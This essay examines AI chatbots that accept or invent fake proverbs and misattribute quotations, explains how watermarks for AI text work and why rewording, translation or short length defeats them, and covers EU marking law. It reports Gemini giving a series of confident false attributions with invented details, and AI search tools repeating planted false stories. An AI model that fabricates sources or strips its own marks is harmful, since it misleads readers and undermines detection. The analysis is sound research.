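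These answers are partly defensible. Someone who looks up a phrase has usually met it somewhere, and many real proverbs sound just as odd as invented ones. Few English speakers would guess that "an axe in the house saves the carpenter" is a German proverb. A system that dismissed every saying it didn't recognise would fail readers who ask about rare but genuine ones. But Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* blames the feature for assuming that the badger sentence was an established phrase, and these reasons don't justify that assumption. The Overview could have flagged the sentence as unfamiliar and then offered the same interpretation.

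Google had already tried to stop Overviews from appearing for nonsensical searches, after some embarrassing answers in 2024. Such a filter might catch "You can't golf without a fish", which Engadget invented, but it would probably miss a newly invented proverb about patience because the proverb would make sense.

Tom's Guide's *I invented a fake idiom to test AI chatbots* describes a later test in which three chatbots were asked to define "I've got ketchup in my pocket and mustard up my sleeve". ChatGPT treated the phrase as real and claimed it had caught on among young people on social media. Gemini answered that it was not a standard idiom, but suggested it might be a joke based on having an ace up your sleeve. Claude also answered that it was not an established expression, and declined to define it.

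Tom's Guide named Claude the winner. Gemini's answer seems at least as useful, because it flagged that the phrase wasn't standard and still helped with the meaning. One prompt isn't enough to rank chatbots, though, and Tom's Guide doesn't say which versions it used.

### Telling real proverbs from fakes

In a larger test, *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave six models 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs and asked them to judge each one. Some were real sayings with one word changed, such as "The sun won't stay behind the clouds", where the original has the moon. Others reversed a real proverb's meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the rest, either by following common proverb structures or by using Persian customs and historical figures. Native speakers then revised these drafts and checked that nobody used them. The test therefore included proverbs written by a language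 model, which a reader might need to check.

In a second task, the researchers gave the models 200 meanings and asked for a real Persian saying that expressed each one. The table shows how often each model accepted a fake saying, and how often it answered the second task with an invented saying or a literal phrase.

| Model | Accepted a fake as real | Gave an invention or literal phrase when asked for a real saying |
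|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62% | 15% |
| Gemma3-27B | 83% | 39.5% |

How often a model invented sayings did not reliably predict how well it rejected fake ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least likely to invent a saying but accepted most of the fakes, while Qwen3 often invented sayings but was fairly good at rejecting other invented ones.

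The wording of the question also affected the answers. Each model judged every fake twice, once when asked whether it was real and once when asked whether it was fake. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes with one wording and 63% with the other. The paper's results and appendix contradict each other on which wording produced which rate, but either way, rephrasing the question could reverse the model's verdict on many sayings. The figures in the table are averages across the two wordings.

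How far a reader should trust a chatbot's "yes" also depends on how many of the sayings people ask about are genuine. Let s be that share, r the share of genuine sayings that the model accepts, and f the share of fakes that it accepts. Then:

P(genuine | model accepts it) = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

The fake-detection test contained no genuine sayings, so this estimate assumes that half the sayings are genuine and that the model accepts 90% of those. At GPT-4.1's rate of accepting fakes, a saying that the model accepts would be genuine 86% of the time. At Claude 3.7's rate, the figure would be 59%, hardly better than the assumed 50%. People may be more likely to ask about sayings they already doubt. If only one in five is genuine, the figures fall to 61% and 27%.

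The lack of genuine sayings also means that a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The models tested are now well behind the newest ones, and they may do better with English proverbs than Persian ones.

Web search helped less than one might expect. Hosseini and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with search on, to sort the answers of all six models, including GPT-4.1's own, into correct sayings, real but wrong ones, and inventions. The two judges agreed with the human experts 58% to 79% of the time, depending on the task and on whose answers they were judging. Models, like people, have trouble interpreting a search that finds nothing, and GPT-4.1 often classed an invented saying as a real one with the wrong meaning.

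### Naming the author

Chatbots often misidentify sources. Fortune (2025) reported that in a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, eight AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time when citing news articles, and their answers rarely indicated uncertainty.

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on quotations. It uses a benchmark, AttriBench, to test whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others. AttriBench has two sets of short quotations. One contains 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black and White men and women. The other contains 7,656 by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White people.

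Models are better at recognising famous authors, so the researchers matched each author with similarly famous ones from the other groups, measuring fame by the number of Google results for the author's name. They then gave 11 models two prompts about each quotation. The direct prompt asked the model to identify the author. The indirect prompt asked it to summarise the context in which the quotation was written, and the model could choose whether to mention an author.

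Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did best on the direct prompt. They named the right author about 25% to 27% of the time on the first set and about 21% to 23% on the second. At least six of the 11 models scored below 10% on both sets. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the first set fell from 26.7% to 13.0%.

A model can score low because it gives wrong names or because it admits it doesn't know, and only the wrong names mislead people. For the first set, the two can be roughly separated, because the paper reports how often each model gave the right name and, for each group of authors, how often it gave no name. The remaining answers gave a wrong name.

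| Model and prompt | Right name | No name | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, direct | 27% | 13% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, indirect | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct | 22.5% | 11% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.5, indirect | 16% | 34% | 49% |

When asked directly, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name for about six quotations in ten. The indirect prompt cut the wrong names by half, but it cut the right ones by half too. One might hope that a name the model volunteers is more reliable than one a user has asked for. That can be checked by counting only the answers that name somebody:

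share of names that are right = right names / (right names + wrong names)

With either prompt, the share is about 31% for GPT-5.1 and about 25% for Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At least for these two models, a name the model volunteered was no more trustworthy than one it was asked to give.

These figures make current chatbots look worse than they probably are. The researchers switched reasoning off in all but one model, which they ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and limited each answer to one sentence. In the main test the models couldn't look anything up, and newer models have since come out. Many of the quoted authors are also obscure. The typical author's name returned about 107,000 Google results, and some returned only about a thousand. Few people could identify the sources of these quotations either, but most would say they didn't know. The direct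 prompt didn't tell the models that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer, which may have encouraged them to guess.

Most of the errors disappeared in another version of the test, where the prompt included the quotation with its correct author, along with four similar quotations and their authors. Accuracy on the direct prompt was almost perfect, and with the indirect prompt GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author only about 4% of the time on the first set. A chatbot that finds a reliable page should therefore do much better than one that answers from memory. However, the experiment always supplied the right author, and a web search may not.

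### Fame and missing names

Accuracy rose with the author's fame in every model, but this pattern doesn't establish Churchillian Drift. The models may have been trained on more quotations by famous authors, with their names attached. The pattern would also appear if a model credited every line to Mark Twain, because it would be right about all of Twain's quotations and none of the obscure authors'.

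Comparing the wrong names with the real authors could show whether models, on average, credit sayings to people more famous than those who wrote them. Berman and colleagues have a measure of fame that would make this comparison easy, but they don't report which wrong names the models gave. They do suggest that a model may sometimes guess an author because a line sounds like something that person would have said. This is close to Geary's explanation of why sayings come to be credited to people known for aphorisms.

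The benchmark also leaves out many of the hardest cases. The researchers removed any quotation that the original collection listed under more than one author. This made sense for a test that needs one right answer, but it probably excluded lines like "Golf is a good walk spoiled", which many websites credit to the wrong person.

Leaving out a name can also start drift. GPT-5.1 identified Alice Walker when asked who wrote one of her quotations, but left her out when asked about its context. With the indirect prompt, it gave no name for 47% of the White men's quotations and 64% of the Black women's, although the groups were equally famous. A summary that omits the author isn't false, but a reader who copies the line from it has no name to pass on, as happened with the golf joke.

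### One quotation and three chatbots

Jon Wiener, a contributing editor of *The Nation*, had saved a quotation about how protesters in Minnesota "shifted the political landscape" but had not noted where he found it. *Adventures With AI* (Wiener, 2026) describes how he asked three chatbots about it.

Gemini first credited Bruce Springsteen, who had appeared at a rally in St. Paul that March. Wiener checked the video and found that Springsteen had not said it. Gemini changed its answer after each further objection. It credited Senator Bernie Sanders, then the writer Naomi Klein, who had not been at the rally, then Ezra Levin, one of the organisers, and then Klein again, this time for a speech about a pipeline. Finally it withdrew all the names and said the rally had not taken place, although 200,000 people had been there.

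Gemini gave convincing details with its false answers. It said that Springsteen had used the words during his headlining appearance, and that Sanders had used them to explain why Minnesota was hosting the main event. Such details make an attribution sound researched. They also gave Wiener something to check, though he could disprove the first name only because a video existed. Most of the people Gemini named are far better known than a typical newsletter writer or local activist, which is consistent with guessing familiar names. But one conversation is weak evidence, and nobody knows who the real author was.

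Microsoft's Copilot told Wiener that there was "no record anywhere" of the sentence, which can't be right, since he had copied it from somewhere. Claude answered that it could not find the quotation and suggested that it might be a paraphrase, a line from a speech or newsletter, or an AI invention that people had passed on as real. Wiener liked this answer best, and it is also how a careful quotation researcher would put it.

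### When the invention is already online

A chatbot that searches the web has a different weakness. It may find the false claim that the reader wants to check and treat it as evidence. Suppose a chatbot writes the lamp sentence and a user posts it as an old Chinese proverb. A reader who doubts this asks an AI search tool, which confirms the proverb and links to the post. The link looks like independent support, but it leads back to the claim the reader doubted. If the reader then posts the tool's answer, the next search will find two pages supporting the proverb instead of one.

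Experiments show that AI models can repeat a false story published online. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray, who specialises in search rankings, describes publishing an AI-generated article in January 2026 about a Google update that had never happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Ray was the only source for the story, but AI Overviews presented it as fact within 24 hours. ChatGPT also repeated it, but with a note that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

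A BBC journalist then tried the same thing by publishing an article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and the Gemini app repeated the claim, but Claude did not.

Google replied that such errors can happen when there are "data voids", topics with little information on the web. Ray thinks this is a poor excuse for a product with so many users, but the term does fit a newly invented saying. Nobody has written about the saying before, so the first post that calls it an old proverb may be the only page that contains it. A false claim about Churchill at least appears alongside what other people have written about him.

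*New sources of inaccuracy?* describes an AI Overview that in February 2025 cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Similarly, a search tool could present a pastiche as a genuine proverb even though its author labelled it a joke and nobody intended to deceive.

A link alone is weak evidence. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews had no support in the cited source. Ray cites a *New York Times* test in which the Overviews were accurate 91% of the time, but for 56% of the accurate answers, the linked pages didn't fully support the answer. The two results may be closer than they look, because the first counts single claims and the second counts whole answers. If an answer makes seven claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking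 support, at least one will lack it 56% of the time.

Someone checking a saying needs to open the link and look at the date. A newspaper page from 1936 is good evidence that people knew the saying before chatbots existed, but a chatbot could have written a post from last month.

There seems to be no documented case in which an AI model repeated an invented saying and its answer was then used as evidence that the saying was real. The closest known case concerns a false biography. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man posed as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. According to court documents, search results and AI answers sometimes identified him as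 a player because of his own social media posts. He also posted screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a 49ers receiver, which made the AI's answer look like evidence for a claim that apparently began with him.

A saying could spread the same way without anyone noticing. The women eventually had a reason to find out who the man was, but a reader loses no money when a model confirms a false proverb, and may never learn of the mistake. A researcher would also need to know that a model had written the saying, and the conversation where it did so is usually private.

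Retrieval can also spread corrections. The British fact-checker Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims, including a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair. After Full Fact published its fact check of the picture, all the models that had been wrong about it gave the right answer. This is an advantage over the older ways sayings spread. If Greg Abbott had asked a chatbot with a search tool about the "fascists of the future" line, it could have shown him O'Toole's correction before he posted it.

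Many articles now describe the badger idiom as made up, which gives models some protection against treating it as real. A new proverb about patience has no such coverage, and fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a harmless line that a few hundred people have shared.

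## Why marks of origin rarely survive in a one-line saying

A reader who doubts a new proverb about patience will probably find that nobody has written about it. The company whose model wrote the proverb has a better chance of identifying it, because it controls how the model picks words and can leave a pattern in them, called a watermark. Readers can't see the watermark, but software with the right key can test for it. Google was already watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, Anthropic began marking Claude's in 2026, and European law now requires AI companies to mark generated text, with some exceptions.

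Watermarks can identify a page of machine-written prose with few mistakes. A proverb is harder because it has so few words to test.

### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method simple enough to work through by hand. It acts at the moment when the model has computed a probability for every possible next token and is about to pick one:

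1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the whole vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the same token and key always produce the same one.
3. The model picks its next token with a preference for green.
4. That token then determines the next split.

Anyone with the key can rebuild every split from the text, without the model, and count the green tokens. If the two lists are equally long, about half the tokens in human writing will be green by chance, while marked text will contain more.

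In the strict version of the method, the model never uses a red token. This spoils some sentences. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but the rule would sometimes forbid it. The softer version adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's internal score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of that token against any red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. At that setting, if two words would otherwise be equally likely and only one is green, the model will pick the green one 88% of the time.

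### Counting the tokens in a saying

The detector compares the number of green tokens with the number expected by chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. By chance, a text would have γT green tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as marked if z is above 4. At that threshold, the test should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000.

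Suppose a saying has twelve tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and every token in the saying is green:

z = (12 − 6) / √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.46

The saying about the borrowed lamp is too short to reach the threshold of z = 4, even if every token is green. When the green and red lists are the same size, an all-green text needs at least 16 tokens to reach that score, and a text with three quarters of its tokens green needs 64. The saying has nine words, or about ten tokens with the full stop, so its highest possible score is 3.16.

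A checker could lower the threshold for short texts. An unmarked twelve-token saying has a 1/2¹² chance of being all green, or about 244 in a million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call such a chance "vanishingly small" even for a dozen words, and conclude that the strict version could identify a machine-written tweet.

Whether a false-positive rate of 244 in a million is low enough depends on how many of the tested sayings are marked. If 1,000 of a million tested sayings come from a model using the strict rule, the test will flag all 1,000 and about 244 that people wrote, so about four flags in five will be correct. A flag is then a useful hint, but a poor basis for accusing somebody of inventing a proverb.

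The softer version leaves some red tokens, which makes short sayings much harder to identify. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model continue news articles, using green and red lists of equal size and δ = 2. Passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, or about 80%, and the detector identified 98.4% of the passages at the usual threshold. The table shows what would happen to twelve-token sayings if each token had the same 80% chance of being green.

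| Flag a saying if it has | Marked sayings caught | Unmarked sayings wrongly flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 12 green tokens | 7% | 244 |
| 11 or more | 27% | 3,174 |
| 10 or more | 56% | 19,287 |
| 9 or more | 79% | 72,998 |

To catch most of the marked sayings, a checker must wrongly flag about one in fourteen of the sayings people wrote. A checker who is strict about false alarms will miss 93% of the marked sayings.

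These figures assume that each token in human writing is green half the time, independently of the others. Real language doesn't fit this assumption exactly, and *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) reports that the scores of unmarked text depart measurably from the ideal curve. The z formula is also an approximation that people normally use for large samples, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) points out, and twelve tokens is a very small sample.

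A shorter green list would make the mark easier to detect. If only a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an all-green saying of twelve tokens scores 6, and the chance that an unmarked saying of that length would be all green is about one in 17 million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues confirm that a short green list and a strong preference for green tokens can mark short text well, but they warn that a stronger mark may distort the writing. This would matter in a proverb, where one clumsy word can ruin the rhythm. A company could therefore put a detectable mark in a one-line saying, but it would probably have to accept worse sayings.

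### Why proverbs leave little room for a mark

A watermark works only where the model has a real choice of words. Suppose a model has written "No pain, no" and gives "gain" a probability of 99%. Even if "gain" is red and every alternative is green, a δ of 2 lowers its probability only to about 93%. The model will nearly always write "gain" whatever its colour, and since "gain" is green only half the time, it adds almost nothing to the evidence.

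The detection failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues show occur in passages where the model had little freedom to choose its words. One passage, which reproduced part of a sports report almost word for word, scored −1.13. Another, full of dates and times in a fixed format, scored 2.40. Two passages with freer word choice scored above 11.

A genuine proverb that a model recalls from memory will therefore carry hardly any mark, which is reasonable, since people wrote it. But an invented saying may also be hard to mark if it reuses a fixed frame. Mieder's recipe for new proverbs, for example, replaces only the two nouns in "No pain, no gain". If those are the only free choices, a model that always picks green nouns leaves a pattern that would appear by chance one time in four. The invented sayings that sound most like old proverbs may be the hardest to mark. The lamp sentence follows no familiar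 frame, so it would probably carry a stronger mark than a variation on "No pain, no gain", though it is still only nine words long.

### Google's SynthID-Text

Google's method, SynthID-Text, uses a tournament instead of a green list. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain it with a three-round example in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software draws eight candidates for the next token according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds.

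To test a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens and averages them. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

The green-list method makes green words more likely than the model's own probabilities would make them. SynthID-Text, in the form Google uses for Gemini, avoids this. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the software draws two candidates and keeps the one with the higher score. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so it wins 75% of the time. But the scores are just as likely to favour "grey", so over many sentences each word appears half the time. When Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini answers, the share of approving ratings differed by only 0.01%.

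The tournament has the same two weaknesses as the green list. A shorter text contains less evidence, and when the next word is nearly certain, most or all of the candidates are the same word, which leaves little to choose between. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger or more advanced models, and that training on human feedback can also make answers less varied. So the mark may become weaker as models improve.

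Copying only the saying out of a conversation also makes detection harder, because the detector needs the tokens before each token to work out its scores. Without the earlier text, it can't rebuild the scores for the saying's first four tokens, so a twelve-token saying has only eight left to test. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' basic method loses only the first token.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that detection "doesn't work well on small samples". In its example, the word after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*" has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. A model asked for the exact wording of a known proverb has similarly little choice of words.

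### Rewording, translation and access to the detector

A long text can lose many of its marked words and still be identified as machine-written. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that a fully marked 1,000-token text would still score about 6.3 if someone changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible. A saying has too few words to withstand such losses. Replacing one word can change the colour of that word and the next. If an all-green saying of twelve tokens loses just one green token this way, its score falls from 3.46 to 2.89.

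People often reword sayings when they repeat them, as they did with the supposed Chinese curse. Such rewording could remove a watermark from an invented saying even if nobody meant to remove it.

Developers of marking systems acknowledge that the marks can be lost. Dathathri and colleagues report that edits, including rewording by another language model, weaken the mark. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that a passage may have no detectable mark if it is very short, or if somebody has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it.

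Translation is a particular problem for proverbs, because people often present them as coming from another language. If somebody translates a marked English saying into Spanish, none of the original words remain. If they translate it with Claude, the Spanish version will carry a new mark from Claude, whoever wrote the English.

Most readers can't run the test anyway. Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and independent researchers, and for some businesses. Each company has its own key, so a fact-checker who doesn't know which model wrote a saying would have to try several detectors. If five companies used the twelve-token green-list test, the chance of at least one flagging an unmarked saying would be about 1,220 in a million, up from 244 with one detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a version with a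 public rule, which would let anyone run the test but make the mark easier to remove.

A checker learns very little from a negative result. The saying may come from a company that doesn't watermark its models' output, or from an open model that somebody runs on their own computer. It may also come from a marked model but be too short for the test to detect the mark. Suppose a checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a saying came from a marked model, and uses the strictest rule in the table, which catches 7% of marked sayings. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to 48%.

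### Metadata, logs and detectors without watermarks

Companies can also attach a record of origin to a file. When Claude creates a supported image, Anthropic adds a Content Credential, a signed note showing that Claude made or processed the file. Cameras and photo-editing programs use the same open standard. The signature makes tampering easy to detect and, unlike a watermark, doesn't depend on the length of the text.

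People often copy a saying from a chat window, retype it or write it on a birthday card, without any file that could carry a note of its origin. If the saying began as words on a picture, a screenshot or a change of format can still remove the note, as Anthropic warns. Copies of "Desiderata" lost Ehrmann's name in much the same way. Even a note that survives is little help in judging whether the saying is genuine, since Claude can put a real proverb on a picture as easily as an invented one.

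A provider could instead keep a searchable log of everything its models write. For short sayings this is technically the most promising method, because it doesn't need a statistical pattern. Two people are unlikely to come up with the lamp sentence independently, so an exact match in the log would be strong evidence that a model had written it. Each entry would also have a date, which a watermark lacks.

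The main objection to logging is privacy. As Dathathri and colleagues point out, the company would have to store everybody's conversations, including those in which people asked about an illness or a divorce. The log would also cover only one company's models, and a search for the exact words would miss a reworded saying. The law firm Freshfields reports that logging is optional under the European Union's final code of practice on AI-generated content, though the first draft required it "where necessary".

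The log would also be full of genuine proverbs, because users ask chatbots for them every day. A log of Meterc and Mrvič's test in Slovene would contain the real proverbs alongside the invented ones. A match would show that the model had written the saying, but not that it was the first to do so. The user might even have typed the saying in and asked what it meant. A researcher would still need to search newspaper archives for an earlier use.

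The remaining option is software that estimates from style whether a machine wrote a text. It can be run on any text without help from the company that made the model, but in 2024 Dathathri and colleagues described its performance as inconsistent. Such detectors did poorly on languages and kinds of text missing from their training, and could wrongly flag more writing by non-native speakers. They also rely on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve.

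Proverbs seem a particularly bad fit for software that detects AI writing by its habits. Anthropic mentions two such habits, overusing the word "quietly" and making contrasts of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". A twelve-token saying has little room to show habits, and neat contrasts are common in genuine proverbs too. A detector that learned to associate balance and polish with AI might flag centuries-old sayings.

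### Machine-written and new are different claims

Even if a company solved all these problems and built a detector that never made a mistake, even with a single sentence, it would detect only whether the company's own model chose the words. A reader who wonders about a proverb usually wants to know whether it has an older source. These two questions can have different answers, as the table shows.

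| Saying | Did a marked model choose the words? | Does it have an older source? |
|---|---|---|
| A proverb that Claude has just invented | Yes | No |
| A genuine Chinese proverb in Claude's own English translation | Yes | Yes |
| "Where there is money, there is crime", which Mieder made up | No | No |
| "Clothes make the man" | No | Yes |

The perfect detector would mislead a reader who used it to decide whether the second or third saying was traditional. Claude's translation would carry a mark because Claude chose every English word, although the proverb is old. Mieder's sentence would have no mark, but it is no more traditional than Claude's own sentence. Anthropic similarly warns that a watermark can't separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

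A longer text doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a chatbot answers a request for old proverbs with twenty sayings of twelve tokens each. Ten are real, and the model had no choice about their wording, so half their tokens are green by chance. The other ten are invented, and 80% of their tokens are green. The whole list has 156 green tokens out of 240 and scores 4.65, which is above the threshold. The detector would correctly identify the list as machine-written, but a reader still wouldn't know which ten proverbs were invented. If the proverbs were tested one at a time, each would again be too short to test reliably.

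A watermark could help expose a false attribution when a long passage is quoted in the speaker's original language. Churchill spoke English, so a model that accurately repeats something he said has almost no choice of words, and therefore little room to leave a watermark. If a long English passage attributed to him had a strong watermark, the words would probably not be his. The same test doesn't work for an English passage attributed to Marcus Aurelius, who wrote in Greek, because the model might have translated a genuine passage itself. A one-line quotation would usually be too short for the test in either case.

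### What Article 50 requires

Companies had commercial reasons not to mark their text. OpenAI dropped its watermarking plans in 2024 after almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use it less if its text were watermarked, according to Search Engine Journal. In the European Union, companies are no longer entirely free to decide whether to mark their text.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says that companies that supply AI systems must add machine-readable marks so that others can detect AI-generated or manipulated content. The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that the technical methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, taking various factors into account.

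Exceptions cover systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input, and systems that authorities use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A tool that corrects the spelling of a user's own proverb would probably fall under the first exception, but a chatbot that writes a new proverb on request would not.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market extra time, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking duty. That date has passed, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish news report, confirmed on the day that the new obligations were taking effect. Anthropic lists all its latest models and many older ones as marked, although some of the older ones may not mark their text reliably if a developer changes certain settings. It applies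 the marks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to Europe.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet the duty. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the part on marking and detection. According to Freshfields, the Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens but not in "very short text" below that length.

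According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, explained this limit by saying that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the limit with major providers. Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 words, more than sixteen times the length of a twelve-token saying. A chatbot that answers a request for a proverb with a single line can therefore leave it unmarked and still follow the Code. If the line is part of a 300-token answer, the whole answer needs a watermark, but a reader who copies only the proverb copies very little of the watermark.

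The 200-token limit comes from the Code, not Article 50. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the July regulation notes that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a company is complying with the law. So the Code doesn't settle whether the Act requires a mark in a one-line answer. But a regulator who insisted on a mark would have to explain how it could be reliable in so few words.

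The European Commission has also published guidelines on Article 50. It approved their content on 20 July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The translations are now available on the Commission's website.

Article 50 also requires some information to be given to people directly, but this does little for someone who comes across an invented proverb. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A user who asks a chatbot for a proverb will know this, but a friend who receives the proverb in a message may not know it came from one. Organisations that use AI must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review or editorial control. A line about patience is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest,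 and someone who chooses it for a newsletter has presumably read it first.

None of these duties requires a chatbot to tell the user that a proverb is new. A company could mark every word of an answer that begins "As the old proverb says" without visibly telling the user that the model invented the proverb.

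## What a model asserts when it writes "as the old proverb says"

A chatbot that calls its own new sentence an old proverb makes a false claim about history, whether or not the text carries a watermark. But people also say false things by mistake or in fun, so a false claim isn't always a dishonest one. Philosophers distinguish lying from misleading, from pretence that the audience shares, and from indifference to the truth. Suppose a best man makes up the lamp sentence the night before a wedding. He could do any of these in his speech:

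- He lies if he tells the guests that people in his grandmother's village have used the saying for centuries.
- He misleads them if he says, truthfully, that his grandmother loved old proverbs, and then recites the line as though it were one of hers.
- He pretends if he credits Confucius with a warning about lending the groom a car, and everybody gets the joke.
- He is indifferent to the truth if he calls the line an old proverb because his speech needs one, and would have called it that whether or not it was.

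### What makes a false statement a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling somebody something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. Many philosophers now reject the part about intention. One of their examples is a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. He knows the dean won't believe him, but the dean punishes only students who confess. The student isn't trying to fool anybody, yet he seems to be lying.

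If these philosophers are right, a chatbot's statement could be a lie even if the chatbot did not intend to deceive. But they need some other way to separate lies from jokes and lines in a play.

*What is Lying?* (Fallis 2009) defines lying using a norm from the philosopher Paul Grice: "Do not say what you believe to be false." On this account, you lie if you state something you believe to be false while believing that the norm is in effect. A man who introduces himself at a party as the Prince of Denmark is lying, but an actor who says the same words in a play is not, because the norm doesn't apply to his lines. A wink can also suspend the norm.

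In *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality*, Fallis revised this definition after other philosophers objected to it. One problem was Mark Antony's speech in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which Antony calls Brutus an honourable man and expects the crowd to understand the opposite. He says something he believes to be false while the norm is in effect, but he isn't lying. The revised definition therefore requires the speaker to intend to communicate something false.

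Jennifer Saul defines lying as saying something one believes to be false while taking oneself to vouch for its truth, unless one is misspeaking or using irony, metaphor or exaggeration. According to Andreas Stokke, a liar says something they believe to be false and proposes to add it to the "common ground", which is whatever the people in a conversation accept for its purposes.

These definitions usually agree, but they can differ when everybody knows the truth. Saul finds it unclear whether people who recite praise for a totalitarian government are lying, because they may not be vouching for anything. Stokke thinks the student lies to the dean, because the student proposes that they both proceed as if he were innocent. Critics reply that people can accept something for the purposes of a conversation while only pretending it is true. Two party guests might talk about "the man drinking a martini"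 when both know his glass contains something else, and it isn't clear that either is asserting anything about the drink.

All three philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. Saul discusses an example in which a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died in an accident. "Your son is fine" would be a lie, while "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine" would be true but leave the woman with the same false belief.

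### What "the old proverb" takes for granted

The sentence "As the old proverb says, a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor" conveys a piece of advice and also the claim that an old proverb gives this advice. The claim about the proverb is a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted. Even someone who asks "Is it true, as the old proverb says, that a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor?" expresses doubt only about the advice and still takes the proverb's existence for granted.

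The phrase can therefore deceive people even when the advice is sound. A reader who finds the advice useful still doesn't know whether it is old. A listener who objects "That's not true" will seem to reject the advice, and has to interrupt in a different way to say that no such proverb exists.

Viebahn (2020), in *Lying with Presuppositions*, explains that a hearer who notices a speaker taking something for granted goes along with it unless she has a reason to doubt it. He cites the linguist Kai von Fintel's view that this works only for uncontroversial information. The existence of an unfamiliar proverb is uncontroversial, since readers know there are many they have never heard.

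Philosophers disagree about whether a false presupposition can be a lie. Stokke thinks it can't, because speakers don't say what they presuppose. He would call it misleading. Viebahn disagrees. In his example, a beggar with no children asks a passer-by, "Could you spare one pound for my ill son?" The beggar has only asked a question, but Viebahn thinks he has lied about having a son. Viebahn defines lying as committing oneself to something one believes to be false, a commitment that people who merely mislead avoid.

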